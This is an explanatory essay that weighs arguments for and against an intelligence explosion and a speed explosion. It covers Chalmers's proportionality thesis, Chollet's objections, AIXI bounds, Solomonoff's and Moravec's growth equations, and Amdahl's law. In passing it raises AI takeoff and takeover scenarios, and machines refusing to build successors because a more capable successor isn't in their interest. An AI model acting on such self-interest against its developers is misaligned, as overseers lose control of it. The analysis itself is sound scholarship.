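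The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer could emulate human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, so engineers could use the same processes. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical helps control the brain, because engineers might be unable to replicate it. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the question settled.

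Arkady Plotnitsky, one of the commentators, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that simulations should capture individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

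Chalmers's other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolved on hardly any planets, beings who asked how hard it was to evolve would always find themselves on a planet where it had. Their own existence therefore tells them little about the difficulty. Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

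The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Later developments have supported this part of the argument, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are products of machine learning. If one of them reaches human level, it will have done so by an extendible method.

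To support the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds for every member of a series by showing that it holds for the first and that, whenever it holds for one member, it holds for the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be a person. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by a certain ratio. If this makes it a better designer by the same ratio, it can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least that ratio, and AI₂ can create AI₃ in the same way. Absent defeaters, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

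A system that was worse than people at most things could in principle start the same series if it could design a better version of itself. Chalmers mentions this as a theoretical possibility, since in 2010 humans were the clearest example of a system that might create something more intelligent than itself.

### The proportionality thesis

The induction works only if each machine is intelligent enough to design a more intelligent one. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

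If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers and the thesis holds exactly, each later generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After n generations, intelligence has multiplied by 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 in the 49th generation. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as one possible standard for superintelligence.

He also describes a case in which the gain halves with each new machine, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine in this series still designs a more intelligent one, as Good said it would, but the total gain never passes about 21%. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each gain is 98% as large as the one before.

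| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 98% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 21 | 1.21 |
| 144 | about 900,000 | 100 | 1.21 |
| Limit | none | about 131 | 1.21 |

Returns diminish in both of the last two columns, but one reaches superintelligence by the hundredfold standard while the other produces little improvement. An opponent therefore has to show that returns would diminish quickly. The result is just as sensitive to increasing returns. If each gain were a tenth larger than the last (10%, 11%, 12.1%), a hundredfold increase would take only 20 generations. These figures don't show when that would happen, because a generation could last a week or a decade.

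The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound, because a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, since they require each machine to be ahead of its creator by at least a fixed amount. This reply defends the logic of the induction, but defining such machines doesn't guarantee that they will exist. The proportionality thesis would be false if the increases shrank as McDermott described, and Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a singularity "may turn largely on those issues". He was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on the thesis.

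A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody that illustrates the problem with Good's argument. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually shrink the gains. A defender of Good can reply that machine designers can enlarge the brain, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. This difference is real, but it removes only one cause of diminishing returns.

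Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the thesis. He argues that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who wasn't vastly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person would design "nothing of importance". A 10% improvement might therefore bring breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10%. The example shows that design ability can rise steeply with intelligence, but it doesn't show how much a more intelligent designer would add to the intelligence of a successor, because the computers Turing designed were much less intelligent than he was.

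Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, provided that people can build the first example and that each example can build the next. It also needs to hold only for long enough, which means 49 generations if each improves on the last by 10%. This limited claim is much easier to defend than a universal law of intelligence, but it still requires a long run of 49 consecutive successes.

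### The argument without a single measure of intelligence

This argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, so that one machine can have 10% more of it than another. Many researchers doubt that, and those who accept a general factor of intelligence in humans may doubt that it applies to machines. Chalmers therefore reformulated the argument in terms of two capacities, which he called G and H.

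G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill. For any system x, G(x) is its level of skill and G′(x) is the highest level of skill in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying if two conditions hold. First, people must be able to build a system with more of it than they have, so that G′ is greater than G for humans. Second, in the systems that follow, G′ must rise at least in proportion to G. For instance, a machine with twice the programming skill of another must be able to create programs with at least twice the skill of any that the other could create. If both conditions hold, programming skill explodes unless something prevents it, whether or not the programmers are intelligent in any wider sense.

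Skill at chess, by contrast, does not amplify itself. A chess program that learns stronger openings is no better at writing chess programs.

H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as scientific reasoning. It only has to depend on G, so that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. H doesn't have to amplify itself, and its dependence on G can be quite weak. Suppose a hundredfold increase in scientific reasoning takes a thousandfold increase in programming skill. If programming skill grows 10% a generation, this requires 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if the two grew in proportion.

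The reformulation helps answer the objection that machine and human intelligence don't fall on a single scale, since G and H can be two different scales. It also helps answer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that a biased measure would at least capture something people value, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

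However, each interesting consequence now needs its own evidence. Programming skill may bring scientific ability with it, but Chalmers finds it less plausible that it would bring wisdom or happiness. He suggests that a machine with great design skill might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself. If it chose to create them, happiness would explode too.

### What could prevent it

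Chalmers divides the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles would mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. Correlation obstacles would mean that such a capacity exists, but that increasing it does little to increase other capacities. Manifestation obstacles would stop people or machines from using a capacity they have.

The halving gains in the table are an example of diminishing returns, which Chalmers considers the most serious structural obstacle. Another is a failure of takeoff, in which higher intelligence is possible but people aren't quite clever enough to create it. The usual image for this is a landscape where height represents intelligence. A designer who takes only small uphill steps may get stuck on a low hill, with higher ground in sight but no uphill path to it. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because the landscape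 has an enormous number of dimensions, and therefore of paths. Designers, unlike evolution, can also leap to a promising hill some distance away. This is plausible for designers who can recognise a better hill, but Chalmers has no argument that they always will.

If machines' programming skill exploded but their other abilities did not, they would be extraordinary programmers but no better at science or diplomacy. This is a correlation obstacle. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely abilities are correlated in machines, and he only suspects that enough of them are to make an explosion interesting.

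Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which can be situational or motivational. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, though he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. A motivational defeater is a lack of will to continue or a will to stop. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might prohibit it, or the machines might refuse to build their successors. Good's selfish machine is an example of the last case. Chalmers adds that a machine might be intelligent enough to realise that a more capable successor isn't in its interests.

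Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle, though he doesn't think it's obvious that there will be any. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first. The same competition would make it hard for any single country or company to hold back for long, although AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026. A believer in the explosion could also reply that one AI+ that strongly wants to create better ones is enough. Chalmers accepts this if that machine is the first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to block it.

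In the phrase "absent defeaters", Chalmers limits defeaters to things that stop systems from using capacities they already have. If the word covered anything that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would amount to the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Rapidly diminishing returns are not a defeater in his sense, so they would refute his argument. An effective worldwide ban would not refute it, because the ban would be a defeater and his conclusion applies only to a world without one.

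### Chollet's objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, rejected the idea in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that its supporters imagine a "brain in jar" that can grow more intelligent without limit, whatever its situation. In his view, intelligence belongs to a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't raise output if the rest of the line stays the same. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

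Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He also asks whether a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He concludes that human brains are specialised in the problem of being human.

The theorem is true, but it averages over every imaginable world, and most of those have no patterns to learn. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the total number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, but it would be useless in a world where past tosses had no connection with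 future ones. A person can also spot alternating heads and tails, which Laplace's rule cannot, so human intelligence is more general than the rule in any world that has such patterns. People, unlike octopuses, have also walked on the Moon, even though their ancestors never lived there. The argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on this everyday sense of "general".

Chollet also argues that a good brain achieves little without the right upbringing. Children who grow up without human contact never acquire normal language, and he writes that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He reasons that if intelligence were the bottleneck, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, which they don't.

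Yudkowsky replies that the most and least intelligent people have brains of nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. Similarly, even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that was no evidence that humans couldn't. He accepts that a mind needs experience but questions whether it needs decades of it. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

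The Go example shows that a machine can sometimes replace centuries of accumulated human knowledge with its own practice. However, Go has fixed rules, and the program could tell who had won as soon as a game ended. A machine testing a new drug would have to wait to see how patients responded. AI design lies somewhere in between, because software can score many experiments automatically, but training a large model takes time and a lot of hardware.

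Chollet's most direct challenge to Good is that artificial intelligence is designed by civilisation, through countless people, books and computers over a very long time, rather than by any individual. He asks whether future superhuman AIs will be able to develop AI greater than themselves and answers "no, no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky thinks this argument tacitly assumes that a single mind can never do better than civilisation has done with a lot of effort, a premise that chess and Go programs have already refuted. He also cites the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, defeated thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. Human groups evidently combine their intelligence badly, because speech is slow. A defender of Chollet could fairly reply that Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so civilisation contributed to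 his play as well as to his opponents'.

The loop doesn't have to run through a single machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement that AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure could produce together. It requires only that the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Chalmers made a similar reply to Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, who feared in 2012 that AI would lack understanding, embodiment and culture. He replied that if minds need bodies and company, engineers can give machines robotic bodies and surround them with other intelligent systems. This answers the charge that the argument depends on a brain in a jar, but it also means that more parts of the system have to improve together, and any of them could become the kind of bottleneck Chollet describes.

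He expects to find plenty. He observes that many systems already improve themselves without exploding. Better manufacturing robots help to make better robots, for example, and money earns more money. When one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back. A brain with smarter parts, for instance, would have more trouble coordinating them. Good had similarly wondered, in a note to his 1962 paper, whether a brain above a certain size would become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can become too large. He preferred a simpler explanation for the size of the human brain, that a larger head would make people top-heavy.

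Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops differ greatly in speed, from the one in a savings account to the one in a nuclear bomb. He also guesses that if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but they had only existing computers to experiment on, AI might progress 50 times faster. At that rate, 50 years of progress would take one year, even though bottlenecks would absorb 95% of the speed-up. Chollet holds that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in AI design. If he is right, faster brains would barely speed up progress.

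Finally, Chollet argues that civilisation's own self-improvement loop has produced only linear progress in science. Physics, he writes, did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although it had better tools and more knowledge to build on. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect in a single machine.

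Chollet's case is strongest here. The economy grew partly because the population did, so its growth doesn't show that intelligence compounds. If science advanced at a steady pace while the number of scientists multiplied, each scientist was adding less than before. The philosopher David Thorstad has made such diminishing returns central to his criticism of the singularity hypothesis. A machine without a bureaucracy might do better, but new ideas would still be harder to find. Chollet's evidence doesn't justify the word "impossibility", though. It concerns how fast returns diminish, and in the table above that rate made the difference between a gain of 21% and a gain of more than a hundredfold.

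### What it means for intelligence to explode

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, thinks a singularity is likely but finds it unclear what would be exploding. *Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines whether intelligence has an upper bound and whether a bound would rule out a singularity. Like Chalmers, Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from intelligence that becomes infinite in finite time. An upper bound rules out infinite intelligence, but it prevents an explosion only if it is close to the human level.

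How close intelligence is to an upper limit may depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter distinguishes intelligence as people intuitively understand it from a numerical measure such as an IQ score, and the two can differ. If the best human scores 50% on an exam, no machine can score more than twice as high, so a hundredfold increase is impossible on this measure. But a machine that scored 99.99% would make one mistake for every 5,000 that the human makes. Whether intelligence has about doubled or multiplied by 5,000 depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones.

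Chalmers had noticed the same problem with logarithmic scales. If intelligence rises from 100 to 10,000 on one scale, its logarithm rises only from 2 to 4, so a hundredfold increase becomes a doubling. He wrote that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Using G and H is a better solution, because people can then ask about particular achievements, such as whether the machine can cure a disease that no human team could.

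The best-known candidate for an upper bound on intelligence is AIXI, Hutter's own model of an idealised agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that a speaker at the 2009 Singularity Summit concluded from AIXI that possible intelligence has an upper bound. However, nobody can build AIXI because its calculations are uncomputable, meaning no program could ever finish them.

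Hutter (2007) also describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It is more intelligent than any other agent whose program has at most length l and takes at most time t. It needs a computation time of about t × 2^l, which doubles with every extra bit of program length. For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, 2^l has 302 digits. AIXI therefore shows that intelligence has an upper limit under one definition, but it gives almost no indication of how intelligent a machine engineers could build.

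Some tasks leave little room for improvement. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Prediction has limits too, since small errors in weather data grow until the forecast is useless. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines research on human expertise and finds that the limits on prediction still leave AI room to improve substantially on human intelligence, perhaps even in fields that are now too hard for people.

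The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence, because ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, even though their levels of intelligence are very different.

There is also a general reason to doubt that the upper limit of intelligence is just above the human level. McDermott, who rejected Chalmers's argument, nevertheless agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close, because evolution has explored only a tiny part of the space of possible designs. Even if the limit is much higher, each improvement could become harder to make as intelligence increases, so the proportionality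 thesis still needs separate support.

Chalmers adds that even if humans were close to the limit of good design, machines could still become much faster. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant people achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. It would work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project did. Chalmers compares the gap between such a being and a person to the gap between a person and a dog, and he agrees with Hutter that greater speed is hard to distinguish from greater intelligence.

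## Why machines that speed up their own design might cause a speed explosion

A speed explosion requires machines that can design computers about as well as people can and that run on the computers they design. The machines don't have to become more intelligent than people. According to Chalmers, a speed explosion could logically happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. He traces the speed explosion argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning.

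### Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's series

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, credited a few thousand creative scientists and engineers with halving the price of computing about every four years. If equally capable machines joined them in equal numbers, doubling the research community, he expected the price to halve every two years instead.

Let c be the size of the research community, which is 1 at the start, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff's two equations are

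dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first means that the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper at a higher percentage rate. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that the price halves every four years when c is 1, which means that it halves every 4/c years in general. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term drove von Foerster's population formula to infinity, and here it drives c to infinity for any positive R. The time this takes depends only weakly on spending. If R is 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to between four and five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to between 21 and 22.

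Most of the growth comes at the very end. With R at 0.1, the community takes just over five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the date when the equations make it infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had kept the price falling so far, and he admitted that confidence in technologies nobody had yet discovered was "a faith based on performance of the past".

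c can rise either when there are more machine researchers or when each one thinks faster, so this is not purely a speed explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, published on the web page *Staring Into The Singularity* (1996), depends on speed alone. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two subjective years, or two years as the designers experience them. Designers who run twice as fast experience two years in one calendar year.

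| Doublings so far | Designers' speed | Calendar time since the start | Calendar time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 years less 34 hours | 17 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4 years less 2 minutes | 1 minute |

The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years in total. As with the hyperbola, an unlimited number of them fit into a finite time.

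Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky on a mailing list that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years. The second point is more serious for a speed explosion, because human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so the historical record fits a doubling every two calendar years just as well. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, accepted this but preferred the subjective version, because research causes progress and the passing of calendar years doesn't. That is reasonable, but factories and laboratory experiments also contribute to progress, and they run on calendar time.

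By then, Yudkowsky no longer defended the series as a forecast. In a mailing-list message about "the Moore's Law argument", Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. His main complaint was that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence rather than just speed. He still thought it useful as a minimum case.

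His 2008 essay also considers how much chip engineers' use of computers speeds up chip design. Yudkowsky proposed testing this by giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they couldn't learn from the design. He guessed that the doubling time would fall from eighteen months to about seventeen. A commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design without powerful computers for simulation. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could link many older machines together at a modest extra cost, though he admitted he didn't know how Intel worked.

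If the engineers were software running on the chips, they would work 64 times as fast after six doublings of chip speed, and progress would speed up by the same factor. A speed explosion depends on this second loop, which exists only to the extent that machines do the designing.

### How fast speed has to grow

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, examines how much the infinite result depends on generous assumptions. He lets W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. He first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. He reasons that a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit each multiply the benefit of the others.

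If people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge (W) grows linearly and computer speed (V) grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all of it, dW/dt = V, and V becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, with dW/dt = 1 + V. Knowledge then grows steadily for a long time while computers contribute almost nothing, and V could be mistaken for an ordinary exponential until shortly before the curve turns upward.

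Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He therefore tried weaker relationships. Their results are easy to see if we divide research into steps that each add the same amount of knowledge. A step takes half as long when speed doubles, so the question is whether the step times add up to a finite total. In the table, the first step takes a year.

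| How speed grows | Years taken by each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with every step | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 2 years |
| With the square of the step number | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | about 1.6 years |
| In proportion to the step number | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | no limit |

The steps in the last row keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their total time to have a limit. The first 12,367 steps add up to ten years, and further steps would eventually add up to any longer period. Speed in this case grows exponentially over time, without a singularity. Moravec was surprised to find a singularity in the second row, because he had expected growth that slow not to produce one.

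Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that if x grows at a rate of x raised to the power 1 + 1/n, it becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives one at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at time 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it still happens for any exponent above 1. When the exponent equals 1, there is no singularity.

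The equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) also avoids a singularity, because it produces double exponential growth. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general condition for this boundary: how quickly the time for each improvement must shrink for a singularity to occur.

Moravec's results strengthen the case for a speed explosion because they show that one could happen without speed doubling on a fixed schedule. But they all depend on the assumption that research takes half as long when thinking is twice as fast, which the equations don't test.

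### How much faster than people machines could think

Neurons are slower than electronic components. They fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor in an ordinary processor can switch billions of times a second. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 120 metres a second, while light in a vacuum travels at about 300 million metres a second. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his estimate that digital components would be ten million times as fast as neurons and could communicate about two million times as fast.

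These ratios compare only the speeds of individual components. A machine might need thousands of operations to reproduce what a neuron does in one firing, and the brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. A computer with components ten million times as fast would think ten million times as fast only if it also matched the brain's parallelism and did about as much with each operation as a neuron does with each firing. The estimates show that the speed of neurons doesn't limit machines, but they can't be used to predict how fast a machine would think.

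A mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives Bostrom's examples. A brain emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. He also imagines a mind at the ten-thousandfold speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is somewhat too long, since a one-metre fall takes less than half a second and would seem to last about 75 minutes.

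Such a mind would have plenty of time to decide to catch the teacup, but a human-sized arm would move no faster than before. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might avoid some of this frustration by having a very small body or by working in a virtual world.

### Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however much time they have.

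Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993 between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, because a dog that can't understand a proof in an hour still couldn't after a century, and extra speed only lets a mind do more of what it can already do.

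Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that a chimpanzee, with about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, can't do in four years what a person does in one. He considers faster research the less interesting part of the subject, because speed alone doesn't raise the difficult question of how better-designed minds would behave.

None of this counts against a speed explosion among human-level designers. People can already design faster processors, so a machine with the same ability would only need to run faster to design them sooner. If there are problems that no person could solve in any amount of time, Vinge's dog example is a good argument that speed alone wouldn't let a machine solve them either. But the difference between a fast mind and a clever one matters much less for problems that people would solve in a thousand years, because a fast enough mind would solve them in a day.

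A speed superintelligence could also use its extra time to study intelligence. Bostrom defines a system's direct reach as the tasks it can do without first building a better system, and he thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. He thinks they have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others. A fast human-like mind could do this only if human-like minds can work out how to build better ones, which is Chalmers's extension premise.

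Fast minds have an advantage over large groups because some work has to be done in order and can't be divided up. The guide to Bostrom's book gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would find it only slightly sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind could generally do at least as well as a comparable group, except possibly a group whose members think in different ways.

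### The steps that faster thinking does not shorten

The main objection to the speed explosion is that designing a computer involves more than thinking. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and the factory takes years to build. A new material has to be heated, cooled and tested, and heat spreads through it at the same rate however quickly the experimenters think. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide in the same series, reports a similar objection from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that faster thought soon has to wait for slower processes.

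Suppose a design cycle takes 24 months, with 18 months of thinking and 6 months of steps that take the same time for any designer. Suppose also that each cycle doubles the designers' thinking speed.

| Cycle | Designers' speed | Thinking (months) | Fixed steps (months) | Whole cycle (months) | Total so far (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
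| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.25 | 6 | 8.25 | 57.75 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 | 96 |

The thinking in all future cycles adds up to 36 months, but each cycle also adds 6 months of waiting, so the total time has no finite limit. As the cycle time approaches six months, growth becomes approximately exponential, with speed doubling about every six months. After ten years the designers would have completed 14 doublings and would run about 16,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if every cycle had still taken 24 months.

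Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in the 1960s while arguing about parallel computers. If a share s of a job can't be sped up and the rest runs k times as fast, the whole job runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. In the example, s is a quarter. Doubling the thinking speed makes the whole cycle 1.6 times as fast, which turns 24 months into 15, and no thinking speed can make it more than four times as fast.

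How much this matters depends on the size of the fixed share. If it were 1%, the process could speed up at most a hundredfold, and the 24-month cycle could shrink to about a week. Yudkowsky's guess that AI researchers thinking 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast implies a fixed share of roughly 2%. Nobody has measured this share for a design process run by machines. An average from today's companies might be misleading, because people have organised the work around human speed and have little reason to get a result a week earlier if an engineer needs a month to interpret it.

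Believers in a speed explosion reply that fast designers would work on the fixed steps too. By the tenth cycle, the six months of waiting would feel like 256 years to them, so they would have good reason to shorten it and ample time to work out how. They could replace some experiments with simulations, choose the remaining ones more carefully, or redesign the factory. They could also improve their own software, which doesn't require a factory.

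The reply is strongest for steps that consist of computation. Simulating a chip takes less time on a faster computer, and so does training an AI model of a given size, although developers have usually used the extra speed to train larger models. The reply is weaker for physical steps, because a simulation of a new material is only as accurate as the theory behind it. Where the theory is uncertain, somebody still has to make and test the material.

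Shortening the fixed steps restores the finite limit only if the total waiting time is finite. If the six months shrink by a tenth with every cycle, to 5.4 and then 4.86, the waiting adds up to 60 months, and with the 36 months of thinking the whole infinite series takes eight years. If the waiting instead falls to 6/2 months in the second cycle, 6/3 in the third and 6/4 in the fourth, it drops more quickly at first, but the total has no limit, for the same reason as in the last row of Moravec's table. The series also has no finite limit if the waiting can never fall below some minimum, even an hour.

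Yudkowsky's model of researchers running on their chips allows for some of this. He assumes that robotics gives them fast sensors and manipulators, and says that if these turn out to be the bottleneck, progress depends on how quickly they improve, not on how quickly the chips do. He also considers a case where chip technology gets stuck for ten years before the next breakthrough. Researchers running 64 times as fast would get through those ten subjective years in about eight weeks. That would work if they were stuck for lack of an idea, but a wait for a factory would take just as long and feel longer to them.

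An absolute limit on the cycle time therefore rules out infinite speed but not an enormous increase. The increase will be small only if the fixed steps take up a large share of the cycle and the designers cannot find ways to shorten them. Chip fabrication currently takes up a large share of the cycle, but it is uncertain whether much faster designers could shorten it, because no engineers have ever had the equivalent of centuries to work on each production run.

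### The end of rising clock speeds

Yudkowsky's series also assumed that processors would keep getting faster. The speed that matters most for a single mind is clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, and it has largely stopped rising. Intel's leading processor of 1985 ran at 16 million steps a second, and its fastest of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, a doubling about every two and a half years. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors reached a little over 6 billion in short bursts. If clock speeds had doubled every two years after 2004, they would have reached nearly 4 trillion.

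Heat stopped the rise in clock speeds in the mid-2000s. For decades, smaller transistors had worked at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock speed without increasing the power that each square millimetre of chip used. But very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Higher clock speeds then produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove.

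As transistors kept shrinking, more of them fit on each chip, and manufacturers used the extra ones to add more processors. Graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time, later became the standard hardware for AI. Single processors also improved by doing more work in each cycle, but far more slowly than before, and the later gains in computing power came mostly from parallelism.

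Eugene Leitl (1996), another member of the mailing list, predicted some of this when Yudkowsky first posted his argument. He wrote that computer power was no longer doubling every two years and that processors were already "in the saturation zone". He expected computer power to jump when massively parallel machines became common, then stop again at the limits of chip manufacturing. He was right about what would follow the saturation but expected the saturation too early, since clock speeds rose almost twentyfold over the next eight years.

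Parallel hardware can still make one mind think faster, up to a point. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that the brain is already highly parallel, so a brain emulation that shares one processor among many simulated neurons will speed up when it gets more processors. Once every neuron has its own processor, adding more won't help. The same is broadly true of language models, which write text one fragment at a time, each depending on those before it. Dividing the calculation for a fragment among more chips speeds up the calculation until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results.

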